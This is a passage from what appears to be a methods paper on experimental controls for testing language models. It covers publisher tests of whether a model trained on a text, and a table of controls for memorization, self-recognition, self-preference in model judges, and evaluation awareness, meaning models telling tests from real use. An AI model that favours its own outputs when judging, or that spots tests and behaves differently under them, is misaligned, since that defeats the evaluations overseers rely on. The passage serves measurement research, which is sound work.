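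A publisher's test can show that a model trained on a text more easily than it can show that the model did not. Hubble's models began to prefer the inserted paraphrase at four copies, and a paragraph on one website may appear only once in a far larger training set, so a model could have trained on it without showing a preference. The publisher also needs authors who will accept either version, which is easier for a software manual than for a novel. Each question sends the withheld version to the company that runs the model, so the publisher should use each pair sparingly. It is too late to choose the version by coin toss for books already on sale, so an outsider has to combine weaker controls.

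### Minimum controls for each property

| Property | Minimum controls | Result that would support the property |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization, before release | Two versions of the same origin; a coin toss for each pair; a positive control with a realistic number of copies | The model prefers the released versions in clearly more than 50% of pairs |
| Memorization, after release | Paraphrasers from several labs, never the tested model; a reference model with the same guess rate on unseen books; a detection question on the same options | The tested model beats the reference on the suspect book by more than it does on unseen books |
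| Self-recognition | Rivals equal in length and quality; every pair of models tested in both directions; simple rules; an outside judge; a model trained to recognize itself as a positive control | Average accuracy over both directions exceeds 50% and the best simple rule; for privileged access, it also exceeds the outside judge's |
| Self-preference | Answers of known or matched quality; an unrelated outside judge on the same pairs; both orders; a version with normalized style | The judge favours its own answers more than the outside judge does; to blame recognition, the bias must also follow what the judge believes about authorship |
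| Evaluation awareness | Purpose crossed with layout and with machine authorship; the same rewriting for every group; balanced accuracy; a model trained to flag tests as a positive control | Verdicts follow purpose when layout and authorship stay the same |
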